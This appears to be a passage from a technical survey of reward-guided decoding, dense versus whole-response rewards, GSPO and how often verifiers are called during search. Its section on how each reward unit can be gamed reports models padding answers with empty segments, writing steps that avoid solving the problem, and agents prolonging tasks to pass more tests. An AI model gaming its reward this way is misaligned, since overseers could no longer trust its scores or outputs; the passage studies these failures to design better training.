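$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss uses only complete answers, so a reward model can minimise it and still give prefixes arbitrary scores, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. In their extreme example, the model scores every finished answer correctly and every prefix 0. A system that used those scores to choose each token would get no guidance until the last token.

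Real reward models usually do better than that. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model's scores for partial and finished answers on 50 prompts. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. Some of this rise is automatic, because a longer prefix contains more of the finished answer. The scores are least informative at the start, when steering could change the answer most.

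Guiding every token with a reward model meant for complete answers can make a model worse. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on the small base model Qwen3-1.7B in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. The average reward rose from −6.5 to −3.5 on harmful requests but fell from 1.8 to −9.6 on ordinary instructions. With a scorer trained on unfinished answers, the averages were 16.3 on harmful requests and 5.5 on ordinary instructions.

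### The expected final reward

To choose between two prefixes, a system needs to know how good the finished answer is likely to be after each one. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the expected final reward when the original model writes the rest:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid x, y_{1:t}\big]$$

This is the familiar rollout average, with quality in place of harm, and StreamGuard's harm forecast is a quantity of the same kind.

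Mudgal and colleagues trained prefix scorers in two ways. In the first, the model writes a complete answer and the scorer learns to predict that answer's reward from every prefix. Each target is noisy because it reflects a single continuation, but the noise averages out over many answers. In the second, called CD-Q, the scorer learns to match the average of its own predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the model's probability of choosing that token. Only the last token's target is the actual reward. When the reward was the answer's length, CD-Q's predictions were much less noisy than the first method's.

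On finished answers, the prefix scorers matched human preferences for 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the ordinary reward model.

Rashid and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no rollouts. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and label the preferred answer's prefix as the better one. This label can be meaningless for a particular pair, for example when both answers begin "There are". But scores learned from a large dataset reflect how often answers with a given beginning are preferred. These scores describe continuations in the dataset, which may differ from what the guided model would write.

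*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible continuation instead of the average. A prefix with one excellent continuation in a thousand therefore scores highly. This score makes sense if the system will keep steering and can find that continuation, but it is misleading if the model writes the rest unaided.

### Filtering without foresight

Suppose a model is asked how many species live in a remote lake, and a filter rejects answers that give a false figure. Accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0. The model begins half of its answers with "The exact number is" and the other half with "Estimates vary". The filter accepts 10% of the answers that begin with "The exact number is" and 90% of those that begin with "Estimates vary".

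Of 1,000 complete answers, 500 begin with "The exact number is" and 500 with "Estimates vary". Filtering whole responses accepts 50 from the first group and 450 from the second, so 10% of the accepted answers begin with "The exact number is".

Now suppose the filter checks each part as soon as the model writes it, and the model rewrites only the part that fails. Both openings pass because neither contains anything false. Half the answers must then continue from "The exact number is", and the model rewrites the continuation until it passes.

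| | "The exact number is" | "Estimates vary" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's openings | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptable continuations | 10% | 90% |
| Share after filtering whole responses | 10% | 90% |
| Share after filtering each part without foresight | 50% | 50% |

Both methods let through only acceptable answers, but the part-by-part filter makes one kind of acceptable answer five times as common as it should be. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) attributes this distortion to committing to a prefix even when its most likely continuations are errors. The model would rarely have written the overrepresented answers on its own, so they may be strained or odd.

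The effect also appears in a much simpler task from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026). A model writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The sequences 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time. A filter that doesn't look ahead leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 100 appears half the time, and 010 and 001 a quarter each.

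The correction is to weight each next token by how likely it is to lead to an acceptable answer. If $h$ is that chance for a given prefix, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability of a next token $v$ as

$$P(v \mid y_{1:t}, \text{acceptable}) = p(v \mid y_{1:t})\,\frac{h(y_{1:t}, v)}{h(y_{1:t})}$$

If we treat each opening as a single token, the formula gives "The exact number is" a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1/0.5 = 10\%$, the same share it gets from filtering whole responses. So the distortion comes from the lack of foresight, and a system that knows the values can act on small units without causing it.

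Acting early can also save a lot of work. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes random strings of a, b and c, and only strings without a c are acceptable. For a string of 20 letters, a whole-response filter needs about 3,300 attempts on average, while a filter that redraws each c as soon as it appears draws about 30 letters in total.

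But small errors in the values can build up. Suppose the scorer overestimates the value by 10% whenever the latest letter is "a". The system then picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, it writes "a" 524 times on average instead of 500, and that excess of 24 is larger than the normal variation of about 16. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that letting the system delete recent text at random, with probabilities based on the same imperfect values, can keep the errors from building up, though this takes extra computation.

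### Steering each token

With graded rewards, a system can shift the model's probabilities towards better continuations instead of filtering. Mudgal and colleagues multiply the probability of each possible next token $z$ by its exponentiated value:

$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{1:t}) \propto p(z \mid x, y_{1:t})\, e^{\lambda V(x, y_{1:t}, z)}$$

The operator sets $\lambda$ to control the strength. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model writes as usual. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and values of 0.2 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 2$, their weights are 0.90 and 1.98, so their new probabilities are 31% and 69%.

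Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off at each token between a higher expected reward and staying close to the original model. It doesn't give the best trade-off for the whole response. In the lake example, with $\lambda = 5$, 2% of answers begin with "The exact number is". Weighting each complete answer by $e^{\lambda r}$ instead would raise that share to 11%. The share would never fall below 10%, however large $\lambda$ became, because an acceptable answer earns the full reward whichever way it begins.

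Rashid and colleagues compared token-level steering with best-of-$K$, which writes $K$ complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. These are average rewards over 100 samples per task:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Reward model trained on whole answers | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
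| Best of 10 complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries. It helped less with general instructions, though Rashid and colleagues found that gain statistically significant. The gain on dialogue was 0.09, which is small compared with standard errors of about 0.2. Best-of-10 did far better on dialogue and general instructions, but it adds nine times the computation of a single answer. Steering the 7-billion-parameter dialogue model with a much smaller reward model added only about half the computation of a single answer. Steering added 4.3 times that computation for summaries, where the base model was small.

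Hu and colleagues reduced computation by steering only where the model is uncertain. At each token they measure the entropy, which is high when the model gives several next tokens similar probabilities, and call the scorer only when it exceeds a threshold. They usually got the best results from steering 20% to 80% of tokens. Steering more than 80% brought no improvement and sometimes made answers worse. Steering about 20% matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random worked less well. They caution that a token can have large consequences even when the model is confident about it.

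They also changed how the scorer learns. The usual method pushes the score at every position towards the final reward, whereas theirs requires only that the scores average to that reward. This raised the average reward from 3.1 to 5.5 on ordinary instructions. But many sets of token scores have the same average, so the method doesn't guarantee that each score is the true value of its prefix.

### Choosing among blocks

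An operator can also apply best-of-$K$ to short blocks. The model writes $K$ possible continuations of $M$ tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest value and repeats from there:

$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} V(x, y_{1:t}, z_k)$$

If $M$ covers the entire answer, this is ordinary best-of-$K$. In the lake example, with accurate values and blocks as long as the openings, the system picks "The exact number is" only when all $K$ candidates begin that way. With $K = 4$, that happens 6% of the time.

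Steering by blocks is also less sensitive to delayed scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the scores lag by a single token, token-level steering gets no guidance, because the scores can't distinguish between the candidates. With a block of 16 tokens, the same lag would hide only the last token's effect.

In Mudgal and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, steering each token was only slightly better than standard training methods, while choosing among blocks of tokens helped substantially. Larger blocks did better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size they tried. When the reward was the length of the answer, choosing among 6 blocks did as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. For helpfulness and summaries, though, choosing among complete answers (best-of-$K$) still did better.

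*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict the last result. On a similar dialogue task, repeatedly choosing among four 16-token blocks earned a higher reward than choosing once among 16 complete answers of 256 tokens. However, the two studies hold different things constant. Mudgal and colleagues compare methods that move the model equally far from its usual behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Their upper bound on this divergence for one choice among $K$ options is $\ln K - (K-1)/K$. The bound is 1.8 for one choice among 16 answers, but 10.2 for sixteen successive choices among four blocks. The repeated choices apply much more selection, so a higher reward is expected. Mudgal and colleagues saw clear signs of overfitting to the reward when the KL divergence exceeded about 10.

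The practical advantage of blocks is a shorter wait before text appears. If the candidates run in parallel at 80 tokens per second each, a user waits 0.4 seconds for a 32-token block rather than for the whole answer.

### Credit for each part of an answer

Training raises the probability of tokens that received more reward than expected and lowers it for the others. When a response gets a single reward at the end, that reward applies to every token. If a 200-token answer is helpful except for a rude final sentence, a low reward makes all 200 tokens less likely. The helpful parts also appear in good answers, so these penalties tend to cancel out over many samples, but they slow learning. Working out which parts of a response led to its reward is called credit assignment.

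GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model write a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

Rollouts can divide the credit more precisely. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), VinePPO samples continuations from intermediate positions to estimate the value there. For the earlier 160-token response, that meant 3,200 rollouts, 20 at each position. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates values only at segment boundaries, so 16 segments would need about 320 rollouts. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge to pick one potentially decisive segment and runs rollouts only at its two ends, which would take 40.

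*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the right density of rewards depends on the task. It also describes a method that avoids rollouts when the correct answer is known, by computing the probability the model assigns to that answer at each boundary.

### A comparison of four units

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, compared rewards per token, segment, sentence and whole response. They start a new segment wherever the model's entropy exceeds a threshold, because they expect words within a phrase to be easier to predict than the start of a new phrase. Their reward model learns from ordinary preferences between whole responses and scores each response by averaging its segment rewards.

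They then trained Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to a reference model's. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers:

| Reward given for each | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
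| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |
| Segment, scored by the whole-response reward model | 14.4% | 6.5% | 691 |

In the last row, the reward model for complete answers scored unfinished ones during training, and the model being trained ended up worse than before. In the opposite swap, the segment reward model gave only one score at the end, and the adjusted win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with ordinary whole-response rewards. The segment model was therefore no better at judging answers, and the gain came from spreading its rewards through the text.

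Segment rewards also scored highest on two other models. Token rewards beat whole-response rewards by about 3 points on both models, whereas the two methods nearly tied on Phi3-mini.

However, the details of the training matter more than the unit. Yin and colleagues adjust each segment's reward for its position, because typical rewards differ between the beginning and end of an answer. When they used the same adjustment at every position, the segment version's adjusted win rate fell 13.8 points, from 31.1% to 17.3%, while the difference between segments and whole responses was only 4 points. They trained the sentence and token versions with standard recipes, which may have suited those units less well.

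The sentence result is also weak evidence about full sentences, because the splitter cuts at commas and colons, so many of its "sentences" are only phrases. The segment version may have done better because of where it cuts or how it adjusts the rewards.

### Whole-response updates and GSPO

The unit that earns a reward can differ from the unit that the training algorithm uses for its updates. For efficiency, developers usually sample a large batch of answers and then update the model several times. By the later updates, the answers come from an older version of the model. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by how much its probability has changed:

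$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It also clips these ratios, so a token stops influencing the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction the reward pushes it.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the token weights are a mistake. Such ratios correct for a changed distribution only when averaged over many samples, and training has just one sampled token at each position. The weights therefore mostly add noise, which builds up in long answers and can cause the model to collapse. Since the reward covers the whole response, Zheng and colleagues say, the correction should too. Their method, GSPO, gives every token in a response the same weight:

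$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO takes the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and drops the entire response from the update if that mean moves too far from 1. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004, which still allows the probability of a 1,000-token response to rise by about 49%.

On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, GSPO learned faster than GRPO with the same amount of computation, although it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. It was also more stable on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After one update, about 10% of the parts handling a given response changed, which made the token ratios jump, so GRPO needed a workaround that GSPO didn't.

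Several later papers question why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the sequence weight but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. This is plausible because the narrow clipping limits keep the weight close to 1, and a weight of 1.0004 changes almost nothing. The benefit may come from which responses the clipping discards.

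*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) defends token weights as an approximation. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

as long as the changes are small. For 1,000 tokens that each become 0.01% likelier, the true ratio is 1.105 and the approximation 1.1. If each becomes 0.1% likelier, the figures are 2.72 and 2, so token weights are reasonable only while the new model stays close to the old one.

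*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GSPO's weight isn't an exact correction either. In the 1,000-token example at the upper limit, the exact weight for the response would be 1.49, while GSPO's is 1.0004. Exact weights vary so much that they make training unstable. GSPO's weight avoids this but introduces some bias.

Others object that a shared weight is too coarse. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that it obscures which tokens deserve credit and that the tight clipping can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) proposes segments based on entropy as an intermediate unit.

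GSPO changes the unit of correction but leaves the unit of reward open, so it doesn't settle whether rewards should be dense. Zheng and colleagues offer a variant that keeps the whole-response ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. A developer could therefore use segment rewards with whole-response clipping.

### How each unit can be gamed

With whole-response rewards, the most common form of reward hacking is writing longer answers. Yin and colleagues' whole-response training made answers 47% longer, though their length-adjusted scores also improved. When Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness, answers also grew longer. Subtracting a reward for length restored the original length but lowered the win rate.

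Smaller units add another opportunity, which is to change the number of units. Suppose three segments earn 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and the model adds a polite but empty sentence that earns 0.9:

| How the rewards combine | Before | After | What the model can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.7 | any extra segment with a positive reward |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.675 | extra segments that score above average |
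| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | leaving out difficult parts |

When segment rewards are summed, a model can raise its total by padding its answer with more segments. Yin and colleagues remove most of this incentive by subtracting the typical reward, so that an average segment earns about zero. Without any such correction, answers grew to 2,446 characters and the adjusted win rate fell to 19.6%.

Rewarding each segment for how much it changes the expected final reward, as advantages do for reasoning steps, also discourages padding. But if the final reward favours long answers, an empty sentence raises the expected reward, so the segment rewards encourage padding.

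*Stop Summation* (2025) describes three ways models exploited training that summed the rewards for reasoning steps. Some wrote steps that only discussed the problem, because those scored better than attempts to solve it. When training penalised responses with more steps, a model put everything into one step. Others wrote almost nothing, and the reward model scored these meaningless steps highly because it had no information about whether a solution would follow. The paper recommends using the minimum step reward instead of the sum.

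Token-level rewards can fail to penalize repetition. In an example from Yin and colleagues, an answer about earthquakes repeats its last sentence several times. The token-level reward model still gave high rewards to words in the repeated sentences, while the segment-level model gave those sentences consistently low rewards. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a word such as "tectonic" looks equally relevant each time unless the scorer accounts for the repetition.

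Agents on long tasks can prolong their work in the same way. *T1* (2026) trains a command-line agent with a reward for each test its work passes. This can encourage the agent to keep going just to pass more tests, so *T1* monitors the number of turns. It also avoids dividing rewards by the highest count in each batch, because one extreme attempt would then change the reward for all the others.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that token-level rewards worked less well than step-level ones for agents, possibly because they add noise. It recommends making the credit for intermediate steps depend on whether the agent completes the task, so that a failed attempt isn't rewarded for steps that merely look good. The method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* has a similar safeguard. The judge nominates segments, but a segment receives a bonus only if rollouts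 confirm that it improved the outcome.

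## Choosing how often a verifier is called during search

A developer with the budget for many attempts at a problem can use one model, the generator, to write them and another, the verifier, to select which ones continue. The verifier is usually a process reward model trained on step labels or rollouts. The developer can call it as often as the budget allows.

With best-of-N (called best-of-K earlier), the developer calls the verifier once, on N complete solutions. In beam search, the developer calls it after every step. With 16 beams and 4 branches, the generator writes 64 candidate first steps, and the search keeps the 16 that the verifier scores highest. The generator then writes four different next steps for each of those, which makes 64 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. More generally, the developer can call the verifier after every $g$ steps.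 Beam search is $g = 1$, and best-of-N is roughly $g = L$, where $L$ is the number of steps in a solution.

The earlier example of strings without a c showed that early checks save a lot of work if the verifier never makes mistakes. The amount saved also depends on the interval between checks. Suppose a monkey types random letters until it produces a particular 12-letter text. It needs about 312 keystrokes on average if the verifier checks every letter, about 211,000 if it checks after every three letters, and about $10^{17}$ attempts at the whole text if it checks only at the end. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves a similar result for language models. For some tasks with an output of $D$ binary digits, any method without a verifier for partial text needs at least $2^{D-1}$ calls to the generator on average, which is about 537 million for 30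 digits.

A verifier sometimes discards the right solution, and ordinary beam search can't recover it. Suppose only one candidate is correct so far, and each check has an independent 95% chance of keeping it. It survives 12 checks 54% of the time, 4 checks 81% of the time and a single check 95% of the time. The best frequency therefore depends on how much work the checks save and how often they discard a good solution.

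### The VG-Search algorithm

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, built a search method with an adjustable $g$, called VG-Search. It keeps $B_1$ beams and gives each one $B_2$ branches:

1. The generator writes $B_1 \times B_2$ candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores the candidates, and the search keeps the best $B_1$.
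3. The generator extends each survivor by $g-1$ steps without a check.
4. The generator writes $B_2$ alternatives for the next step of each survivor, and the search returns to the second stage.

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. If a step has $T$ tokens, the generator has $P_g$ parameters, and the verifier has $P_v$ parameters and processes $\alpha$ tokens per call, the total is

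$$C = 2B_1\,\frac{L}{g}\,\big[\,T\,(g-1+B_2)\,P_g + \alpha\,B_2\,P_v\,\big]$$

The fraction $L/g$ is the number of cycles. The first term in the brackets is the writing in one cycle, and the second is the checking. Take a solution of 12 steps with 50 tokens each, a generator with 7 billion parameters, a verifier with 1.5 billion that reads 50 tokens per call, and 4 branches. The computation for each beam is then:

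| Check every | Steps written | Verifier calls | Operations, trillions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step | 48 | 48 | 40.8 | – |
| 2 steps | 30 | 24 | 24.6 | 40% |
| 3 steps | 24 | 16 | 19.2 | 53% |
| 4 steps | 21 | 12 | 16.5 | 60% |
| 12 steps | 15 | 4 | 11.1 | 73% |

Checking every third step instead of every step saves 21.6 trillion operations, and 78% of that comes from the generator, which writes less because VG-Search branches only once per cycle. If all four branches ran for three steps before each check, the generator would still write 48 steps, and the saving would be only 12%.

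The 53% saving is also slightly too high, because it leaves out the two unchecked steps that the verifier has to process before it can evaluate the third. Including them reduces the saving to 50%. Chen and colleagues count only one verifier token per call, which also gives a saving of 50%, nearly all of it from the generator.

The last row differs from true best-of-N, which would write four complete solutions, or 48 steps. VG-Search writes 15 steps because only one of the 12 steps has alternatives. Raising $g$ therefore makes the search check and branch less often. With the same total computation, a search with $g = 3$ can also keep about twice as many beams as one with $g = 1$. Any of these changes could explain an advantage for $g = 3$.

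### Strong and weak generators

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models on MATH-500, which contains 500 of the MATH problems, treating each blank line in a solution as the end of a step:

| Generator | Verifier | Best $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Skywork, 7 billion | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, not specialised in mathematics | Skywork, 1.5 billion | 1 |

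For the strongest generator, peak accuracy was about 4 points higher with $g = 3$ than with $g = 1$. It reached about 88% with a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. The weakest generator did best with a check after every step. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong generator can write several correct steps in a row, so the developer can use the saved computation for more beams.

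Many of the checks also added little information. In more than half of cases, a verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. But this figure doesn't show which checks are redundant, so a developer who drops two out of every three will sometimes drop one that would have caught a mistake.

Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, presumably because the generator made more mistakes. On AIME, a much harder competition, less frequent checks tended to work better once the budget was large enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems benefit from wider exploration, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable on them. If the verifier is less reliable, harder problems create more errors to catch but also make the verifier worse at catching them.

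They then chose $g$ for each difficulty level and budget using 250 separate problems, and tested the choices on MATH-500. The table also includes DVTS, which splits the beams into several independent searches so that they don't all converge on one approach:

| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | VG-Search, tuned | VG-Search's cost relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
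| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 89.5% | 90.4% | 59% |

The lead over DVTS is only 0.4 to 0.9 points, or two to five problems out of 500, so the compute savings are the more convincing result. The largest gain in the abstract, 3.6 points over best-of-N, comes from choosing $g$ on the test problems. The tuned $g$ also stays fixed for the whole solution, although a developer might want more checks during a hard derivation than during routine arithmetic.

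### Later tests with imperfect verifiers

Chen and colleagues' experiments, published in 2025, tested small models only on mathematics. Most later tests also use small models, but they cover more subjects and more kinds of verifier. These later tests suggest that frequent checking often fails because the verifier's scores are poor or the search relies on them too heavily.

Reasoning models seem to need very few checks. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to predict from any point in a solution whether the final answer would be right. They used it to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 30 AIME problems of 2024, calling it after each block of tokens and trying block sizes from 16 to 16,384. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets tested, and smaller blocks did worse. Solutions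 averaged about 11,200 tokens, so the verifier scored each one about three times.

With 256 attempts per problem, this search solved 45.7% of problems from four competitions. A vote among complete solutions, weighted by the same verifier's scores, solved 43.2%. The search helped only when Wang and colleagues chose the final answer by weighted vote, not when they picked the top-scoring solution.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared beam search with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the verifier was the process reward model made for it. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and beam search 71.9%, a difference that isn't statistically significant, but beam search generated far more tokens. At least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so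 the verifier sometimes chose a wrong solution when a right one was available.

Its scores were also less informative earlier in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect forecaster would do worse early, when the outcome is still uncertain. Beam search has to use those early scores to choose which partial solutions to keep, while best-of-N can use the more informative later ones.

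Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose one candidate in a pool of $n$ is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by $\Delta$, and every score includes random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The top-scoring wrong candidate is usually one with a lucky error, which raises its score by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. This advantage exceeds the true gap when the pool is larger than

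$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise and 91 if the gap is three times the noise, so a better verifier allows a much wider search.

The test covered about 6,000 questions in ten subjects, with a check after every step and up to 16 candidates per check. When a process reward model chose the steps, three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 3.4 to 8.9 points higher than when they wrote a single solution. When the search instead favored the text to which the generator assigned the highest probability, one generator's score stayed level and the other two fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

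The experiment shows that the scorer matters, but random noise is a doubtful explanation for the losses. The formula assumes that only one candidate is right, no matter how large the pool is. If a fixed share of candidates is right instead, a larger pool makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely to be right, even with noisy scores. A scorer that consistently gives higher scores to certain wrong steps, such as fluent steps that add nothing, would explain the losses better.

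A test from November 2026 separates the frequency of checks from the way the search uses them. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, guided a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets covering science, common sense and logic:

| Method | Verifier checks | MATH | Average of five sets | Tokens written per MATH problem |
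|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | never | 70.6% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Weighted vote among 25 solutions | at the end | 80.5% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search, scoring whether steps are correct | every step | 77.4% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, predicting the final outcome | every step | 80.1% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Random acceptance of steps, then a vote | every step | 81.1% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

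Checking every step produced both the lowest and the highest average accuracy, depending on what the verifier scored. Beam search that scored each step for correctness generated 34 times as many tokens as a single attempt and was less accurate on average. One reason is that a step that only restates the problem contains no mistake, so the search keeps it. A verifier that predicts the final outcome can give such a step a low score, and using one raised average accuracy by 12.7 points while still checking every step.

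The method in the last row uses both kinds of score but doesn't always keep the best candidate. If $V$ is the estimated chance that a step is correct and $Q$ the estimated chance of eventual success, it accepts the step with probability

$$w = (V \cdot Q)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search relies on the verifier. With $V = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.8$, the method accepts the step 72% of the time when $\alpha = 1$ and 4% of the time when $\alpha = 10$. After five rejections, it picks one of the five rejected steps at random, favouring those with high scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. The randomness keeps the solutions different, so one wrong score is less likely to affect them all in the same way.

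Fadeeva and colleagues averaged 63.1% with $\alpha = 10$, their best setting, and 59.5% with $\alpha = 1$, almost the same as voting among finished solutions. The verifier was trained on mathematics problems like those in MATH, and beam search stayed competitive on MATH as the budget grew. On science questions and harder olympiad problems, larger budgets eventually made beam search worse.

Some theory still favours early pruning for long solutions. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that the existing guarantees for best-of-N can require exponentially more samples as solutions get longer, while a version of beam search needs only polynomially more. Their search prunes by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only on finished answers. The proof assumes that the beginning of the best answer is always more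 probable than any other beginning of the same length. Under that assumption, a model that chose its most probable token each time would find the best answer without search. The theorem therefore offers little help when the generator prefers a wrong approach.

### GRACE and the assumption that finer checks are better

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, try to derive the best frequency from a formula. Their framework, GRACE, uses a scale that runs in the opposite direction to VG-Search's. Write $f$ for it here, with $f = 0$ for one check at the end and $f = 1$ for a check after every step. With a budget $C$, a developer can afford

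$$N = \frac{C}{C_{\text{gen}} + c_0 + c_1 f}$$

solutions, where $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of writing one, $c_0$ the cost of a final check and $c_1$ the extra cost of checking every step. If these are 100, 5 and 45, a budget of 1,050 pays for 10 solutions with a final check or 7 with step checks. GRACE weighs the lost solutions against better judgement of the remaining ones. It predicts that step checks win when the budget is large or the problem is hard.

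With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, the adaptive method scored 78.5% on MATH-500, compared with 76.1% for beam search and 73.8% for best-of-N. On AIME it scored 36.7% against 33.3% for beam search, which is 11 problems out of 30 instead of 10. The breakdown of the MATH-500 results only partly supports the prediction:

| Problems | Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
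| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Krasniqi and colleagues write that step checks win at the high budget for both levels of difficulty, but best-of-N is still 2.3 points ahead on easy problems. The results support using step checks on hard problems, as Chen and colleagues found within MATH. However, the two methods use different verifiers, so even the difference on hard problems may not be due to frequency alone.

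The theory has more serious problems. Its formula for the chance of choosing a right answer is

$$F = 1 - (1-\delta)^N(1-P_{\text{sel}})$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that one solution is right and $P_{\text{sel}}$ is the chance that the verifier identifies a right one. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $N = 4$, there is a 34% chance that any of the four solutions is right. If $P_{\text{sel}}$ is 0.5, the formula gives a 67% chance of choosing a right one, which is impossible. Multiplying the 34% by 0.5 gives 17%.

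The paper also calls $\delta$ the difficulty, although a higher $\delta$ means an easier problem. Its main theorem treats a higher $\delta$ as harder, which reverses the meaning of the result. The algorithm writes every solution to the end before scoring it, so the model leaves out pruning, which is the main benefit of checking during a search.

GRACE also assumes that a verifier always becomes more accurate as it checks more often. That is plausible if the verifier reads a finished solution and can examine each step in the context of the others. During a search, it has to judge unfinished work, and Cinquin and colleagues found that earlier judgements were less reliable. Wang and colleagues got worse results from finer blocks, and Fadeeva and colleagues found that step checks could do worse than no checks at all. A developer should therefore measure a verifier's accuracy at each candidate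 frequency before relying on a formula like this one.

### When the checker is sound

A sound checker never accepts a wrong result. The main examples are proof assistants, programs that check every inference in a formal proof. Soundness matters most when right answers are rare. Suppose a generator is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. With a sound checker, every accepted answer is right, however many attempts the search makes.

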